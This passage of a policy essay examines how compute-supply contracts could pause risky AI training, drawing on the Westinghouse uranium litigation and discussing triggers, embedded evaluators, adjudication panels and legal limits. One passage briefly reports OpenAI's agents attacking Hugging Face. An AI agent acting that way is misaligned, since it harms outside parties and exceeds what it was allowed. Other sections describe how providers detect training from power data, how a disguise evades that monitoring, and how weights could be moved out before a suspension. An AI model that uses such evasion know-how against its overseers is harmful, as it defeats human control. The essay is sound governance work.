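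A seller can be responsible for a risk without having foreseen the exact event. Merhige cited a case in which Gulf Oil had to keep supplying jet fuel to Eastern Air Lines after the embargo. Gulf could not have predicted the embargo, but it knew that the oil market was volatile. Another uranium seller, Atlas, also failed with this defence in *Iowa Elec. Light and Power Co. v. Atlas Corp* (N.D. Iowa 1978). The buyer's expert attributed at least a quarter of Atlas's production costs to the company's own decisions. Westinghouse's defence had a similar weakness, since the company had chosen not to cover its promises while uranium was cheap.

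The defence can still be hard to predict. Merhige rejected it in the used-fuel case in 1981, but three years later he excused Westinghouse from permanent disposal because performance had become so different from what the parties expected. He then made Westinghouse pay for storage, and the company appealed.

### How the uranium suits ended

Merhige wanted the companies to settle. In February 1976 Westinghouse agreed to divide the 14.9 million pounds of uranium it had in stock or on order among the utilities at their contract prices. In October 1978 Merhige ruled that Westinghouse had failed to prove its excuse, but added that the utilities were not entitled to "anything near the full measure" of what they had asked for. In a trial on damages, Westinghouse risked owing a ruinous sum and the utilities risked winning much less than they claimed. *An Empirical Case Study of Informal Alternative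 Dispute Resolution* describes this qualified ruling as a way to steer both sides towards a settlement.

TVA settled with Westinghouse in May 1979 for cash, goods and services that TVA valued at $130 million, although Westinghouse put its own cost at $36 million. Each had reason to make the settlement look favorable to itself, but part of the difference was real, because Westinghouse gave TVA mineral rights in Wyoming that were worth more to TVA than to Westinghouse. TVA already owned reserves nearby. A court awarding damages would probably not have arrived at such a trade.

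The settlement with Virginia Electric and Power was larger. The utility valued it at more than $380 million, which it said equalled the full value of its contracts, while Westinghouse estimated the pre-tax cost at about $202 million. Westinghouse agreed to deliver 7.5 million pounds of uranium between 1980 and 1994, about half of the more than 14 million pounds originally promised. The two companies settled a dispute over repairs to the utility's reactors at the same time. They still needed to work together, so both had a reason to preserve the relationship.

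By January 1980 Westinghouse had settled, at least tentatively, 15 of the original 17 lawsuits, which covered slightly more than 85 per cent of the uranium in dispute, according to the Richmond Times-Dispatch's *Westinghouse Accord Clears Court Docket* (1980). Westinghouse lost $74 million in 1979, mostly because of the settlements, after a profit of $243 million the year before. It had also sued 29 uranium producers in 1976, seeking billions of dollars and accusing them of fixing prices through an international cartel. Multinational Monitor's *Westinghouse Suit* (1981) reports that 24 of them had settled out of court or had the charges dropped by April 1981.

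### Renegotiating a binding promise

The utilities did not get all their uranium and the gas producers did not get all their money, but their contracts gave them legal claims they could bargain with. Suppose keeping a promise would cost a seller 1,000 more than the buyer has agreed to pay, and the buyer has a 70 per cent chance of winning damages of 1,000 in court. Leaving aside legal costs, both sides would expect a settlement of about 700. If the seller could cancel for free, the buyer would have no claim and could not expect a settlement.

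The buyer's claim is worth less if the seller cannot pay in full. If the seller has only 400, the buyer has a 70 per cent chance of collecting 400, so the claim is worth 280, or perhaps less if the seller has other creditors. Westinghouse's customers therefore had good reason to accept less than $2 billion from a company that earned $243 million in a good year.

A limited ability to pay also encourages companies to promise too much. Westinghouse would have kept the whole gain from not buying in advance if uranium had stayed cheap, but if the price rose, its customers would bear any loss it could not cover. The customers could have protected themselves by requiring Westinghouse to hold enough uranium or purchase contracts to match its promises. A cloud company that promises compute at a fixed price before it has secured the chips takes a similar risk, and its customer could ask for similar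 protection.

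## What a safety condition in a compute contract would need

The gas and uranium companies argued about prices and quantities, which both sides could measure. A safety condition would concern how a customer trains and tests a model, little of which its compute supplier can see. Neither SpaceX nor the cloud companies have announced such a condition in a contract. According to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Anthropic has written that a credible pause in AI development must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A compute contract would have to settle the same points. It would also need to protect people who rely on the customer's existing models and specify who pays if the supplier cuts off a customer that did nothing wrong.

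### Why ordinary notice periods are too slow

Suppose a developer starts a 90-day run to train an existing model further, and a test on day 1 finds that the model can already break into well-defended computer networks. The supplier learns of the result and gives notice of breach the same day. If the developer has 30 days to cure the breach, the supplier cannot give notice of termination until day 31. If termination then requires 90 days' notice, it takes effect on day 121 at the earliest, a month after the run has finished. A right to terminate for convenience would avoid the cure period, but with the same notice period, supply would still last until day 91.

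Only a right to suspend supply immediately could therefore affect the run. Anthropic already has such a right against customers that break its usage rules, so only the reason for suspension would be new.

Even an immediate suspension leaves the developer with any weights it has already copied. A two-terabyte file takes less than half an hour to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, and developers routinely save copies during a run in case the hardware fails. A clause could require the developer to declare where it keeps these copies and let the supplier block large outgoing transfers once a suspension begins, which the supplier can do without reading the data. But the supplier cannot block a transfer that finished before the suspension, and the developer could continue training from that copy on someone else's chips.

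### What a compute provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that compute providers help governments oversee AI, much as banks help them detect money laundering. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records, check what customers do and restrict those that break the rules. The proposal built on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump has since revoked, but the technical argument does not depend on the order. Providers already collect much of the information this oversight would need, because they use it to bill customers and run their data centres.

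| What the provider observes | What it can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | Who is renting the chips | Whether several customers work for one developer |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Roughly how much compute a job consumed | What the resulting model can do |
| Network layout and traffic | Whether many chips are working on one job | What the data contains |
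| Power use | Probably whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one | What the model is for |

The amount of compute is the easiest to establish. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that number in 29 days. The provider knows how many chips the customer used and how long they ran, but has to estimate how efficiently the customer used them.

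It is harder to tell training from other work. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argued that power use alone could not separate AI training from large scientific jobs such as climate simulation. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, have since done this for a single Nvidia H200 chip, with a probe that took 10 million readings a second. They distinguished training, running a finished model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models they had not used to develop the method. Numerical precision, which some people expect to be higher in training than in running a model, is a less useful signal because developers have trained large models at low precision (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025).

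A provider may be able to detect AI training with a power meter for the whole building instead of a probe on each chip. During training, thousands of chips repeat the same steps together, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated data. Their method caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day of measurements still exposed at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model.

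A provider cannot tell a model's purpose or behaviour from any of these measurements. Training a model to design vaccines could use as much electricity as training one to design viruses. Heim and colleagues concluded that, without access to a customer's code and data, a provider could not verify what data the customer had used or whether it had run a particular safety test. They hoped that "confidential computing", which protects data while a chip processes it, might eventually let customers prove such facts without disclosing anything else.

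### Choosing a trigger

A safety condition should depend on facts that the provider or someone else can check. A provider can tell whether a run has exceeded the compute that the customer declared, or whether the customer is training on chips it rented only to run finished models. The provider could warn the customer when a run reaches 50 and 80 per cent of the declared amount, so that the customer has time to respond. Anyone can check whether a test report arrived on time. Musk has said that SpaceX could reclaim compute from an AI that harms humanity, but that condition is too vague to check.

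A provider should not suspend a customer because of one unusual reading. If each five-minute observation had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, an honest customer would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues' day-long test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, so a provider that ran it daily would wrongly flag an honest customer about once in 1,000 days.

Test results can also trigger a suspension, but they are uncertain evidence. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to know whether results apply outside the tested settings, and the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel thinks evaluations become less accurate as AI systems become more complex. Neither a pass nor a failure would prove whether a model is safe, so a good clause would use a failed test to justify a short halt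 and closer examination.

The supplier does not need to prove danger if the clause requires the customer to keep proving that it has followed the procedure. For instance, new training could stop unless an outside evaluator certified every 30 days that the customer had run the agreed tests and reported the results. A few days' grace would protect a customer whose evaluator was late. The renewable chip licences described earlier follow the same principle.

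### Evaluators inside the company

The certificate must come from someone who can see what the provider cannot. In September, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like access" to Anthropic, and compared them with the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this.

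Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what evaluators should see and no settled way to pay for them. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving embedded access to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

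OpenAI's arrangement is more restrictive. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complain that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages, and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with an employee OpenAI has not approved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and it expects to deepen the relationships.

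The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so. This process protects OpenAI against rumours but would be too slow for a finding that has to stop a training run.

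A compute clause could avoid much of the fight over publication if the evaluator issued a certificate stating only that the model failed a named test on a certain date. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought control over evaluators' reports because they feared leaks of trade secrets. With a certificate, SpaceX would learn that Anthropic had missed a condition without learning how Claude works. The developer would have to agree in advance that the evaluator could send the certificate at once. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in its published principles, instead wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

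Even with good access, evaluators may not get a quick or complete answer. Three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after their July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had six days on site and relied heavily on AI to read the records. In another review, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted the company had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder to check. The developers also choose their evaluators, so a clause should bar a developer from dismissing one that reports a breach.

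### Who decides, and in what order

The supplier should not decide whether a breach has occurred, because it may want the customer's money or, like SpaceX, compete with the customer. If the evaluator also ordered cutoffs, employees might be less willing to talk to it. The two companies could instead appoint a small panel when they sign the contract, pay it a fixed fee and give up the right to replace its members during a dispute. The panel could follow the model of British construction law, under which an adjudicator normally decides a dispute within 28 days and the parties comply with the decision even if they later contest it in court.

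A safety panel would have to be faster. The table applies one possible set of steps to the 90-day training run.

| Day | Event | What happens to the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The evaluator certifies the failed test | The customer gets a warning, and the supplier blocks large outgoing transfers |
| 2 | An automatic hold begins | New training stops for up to ten days, while finished models keep running |
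| 12 | The panel rules | Training resumes, or the hold becomes a suspension |
| 31 | The cure period ends | Training resumes if a repeat test is satisfactory; otherwise the supplier may give notice |
| 121 | The notice period ends | All supply ends |

Training stops 119 days sooner than it would under the termination clause alone. The automatic hold expires after ten days unless the panel extends it. The supplier can enforce the hold by disconnecting the training cluster and watching the remaining chips for signs of training.

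### Innocent users and wrongful suspensions

Most of a developer's customers use finished models, so a pause in training would not affect them if the developer kept enough separate capacity to serve them. A dangerous model already in use is harder to deal with because the supplier cannot easily tell which model a server is running. The developer would have to withdraw the model and offer an older one, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5. If the contract ends, the 90 days of notice give hospitals and other users time to move.

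Payment during a hold should leave the supplier no better or worse off. Suppose the customer normally pays 100 a month. During the hold, the supplier saves 10 on electricity and earns 40 by renting the idle chips to others, so the customer should pay it 50. The supplier then has no financial reason to invent a breach or to ignore one.

If the panel finds that the hold was a mistake, the customer should get its 50 back and some compensation for the delay. The money could come from insurance that both companies buy, so that the supplier does not hesitate to follow the procedure. A supplier that cuts off a customer outside the agreed steps should pay the customer's losses itself. The insurance would be expensive for the largest contracts, because ten days of the capacity Anthropic expects to rent from SpaceX costs about $1 billion at the full rate.

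### Legal limits on a cutoff

Even a supplier with a clear right to suspend service must often use its discretion in good faith. In *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service* (1995), a testing company had cancelled a student's score because it suspected that someone else had taken the exam. The contract let the company cancel doubtful scores but also let the student submit evidence. New York's highest court held that the company had to consider that evidence in good faith, although it did not order the company to release the score. A compute supplier that ignored its customer's explanation could lose for the same reason. A hearing before the panel would reduce this risk.

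The rule against penalties mainly concerns payments. If a customer had to keep paying its full take-or-pay minimum during a suspension while the supplier rented the chips to someone else, a court might refuse to enforce the payment. The 50 in the example is more likely to be enforced because it matches the supplier's loss. English courts allow somewhat more. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who overstayed in a free car park, because the operator had a legitimate interest in deterring this and the charge was not out of proportion to it. Companies might therefore choose English law for a contract that includes a modest safety charge.

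American competition law seldom forces a company to supply a rival. In the best-known exception, the U.S. Supreme Court in 1985 upheld damages against a company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen and had stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. A similar claim against SpaceX would be difficult because Google, Amazon and Microsoft also rent out large amounts of compute. European law puts stricter duties on dominant companies. A panel's written finding would help a supplier show that it acted for safety reasons, but only if the supplier treated its own models and other customers' models the same way.

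Bankruptcy could keep a compute supplier from enforcing the safety condition when the developer most wants to cut corners on safety. Once a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, its suppliers generally need the court's permission to end their contracts with it, even if it has breached them. The court could also approve a sale of the model weights to a buyer that never accepted the safety condition. A government agency enforcing a safety law, however, is largely exempt from the bar on acting against a bankrupt company.

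### Other suppliers and joint refusals

If only one supplier refuses, the customer can take its saved weights elsewhere, which reduces L in the deterrence inequality. The move may be slow. Heim and colleagues explain that training a large model requires many chips in one place, and few suppliers have such a cluster idle. The customer could also divide the work among several providers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites earlier research arguing that authorities could detect this if each provider could classify the work on its own machines. The authorities would still have to combine the providers' records.

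A joint refusal would be more effective but legally risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it. Felstead doubts that safety would be a good defence even if a court did consider the reasons. The U.S. Supreme Court once rejected an argument by engineers that competing on price would endanger the public. Companies that lose such a case owe three times the damage they caused, and state governments can sue even if federal officials decline to.

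Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways developers could pause after a dangerous test result: voluntarily, by agreement with one another, through a shared auditor, or because the law requires it. Felstead considers the shared auditor easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still restrict the others. Existing exemptions offer only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Amodei thinks some coordination will need government support. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) opposes a new exemption and calls the companies' request for one a "ruse".

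A developer could avoid some of this difficulty by making the same promise separately to each of its suppliers. If the panel found a breach, the clauses would suspend its training at every supplier. Some lenders similarly treat a default on one loan as a default on another. The suppliers would not have to agree with one another, but they would still need to avoid coordinating the terms, since a court could infer an agreement between them. A breach would affect only the developer that had accepted the condition. A developer would probably accept such a clause only in exchange for a benefit such as a lower price or a longer supply commitment.

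### Contracts compared with a regulator's order

A regulator does not need a developer's consent to order it to act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the European Union or have it withdrawn. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At the annual revenue rate of $68 billion that Anthropic reached in the third quarter, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

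But the Commission's powers mainly concern models that developers offer in Europe. They may not apply to a dangerous model that a company trains and uses only internally, and the Commission cannot disconnect a data centre in Memphis. A contract could let the data centre's owner do that within a day, wherever the customer is based. More than 170 countries have agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards, though this is more useful for collecting compensation than for responding to an emergency.

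A customer's advance consent can also spare a government an expensive dispute. *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution* (Turner, 2026) reports that the Chinese owner of a Dutch chipmaker is seeking up to $8 billion from the Netherlands over a national security intervention. A developer that had agreed to a suspension clause would have less ground for complaint. But governments can also act quickly, as with the export order against Fable 5, which took effect immediately.

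The main objection to private enforcement is that nobody elected the suppliers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the AI industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his own company was in the lead. A compute supplier with a broad safety clause could decide which developers may compete without having to explain itself to the public. Publishing the clause and the panel's rulings would help, but the two companies would still choose the panel and write its rules, and people harmed by a model would have no vote on either. Contracts would also bind Anthropic but not some of the largest developers, such as Google and SpaceX, which train models in their own data centres and so have no outside supplier that could stop them.

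Amodei has called for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, with inspections like those for aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. Such an agency could work through compute contracts if a law required every very large one to include a suspension clause and let the agency enforce it. The supplier and customer could not then quietly drop the condition, as Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the AGI clause, and suppliers could all refuse the same customer without an agreement among themselves. Heim and colleagues propose applying the same duties to companies that supply their own compute, which only a law could do.
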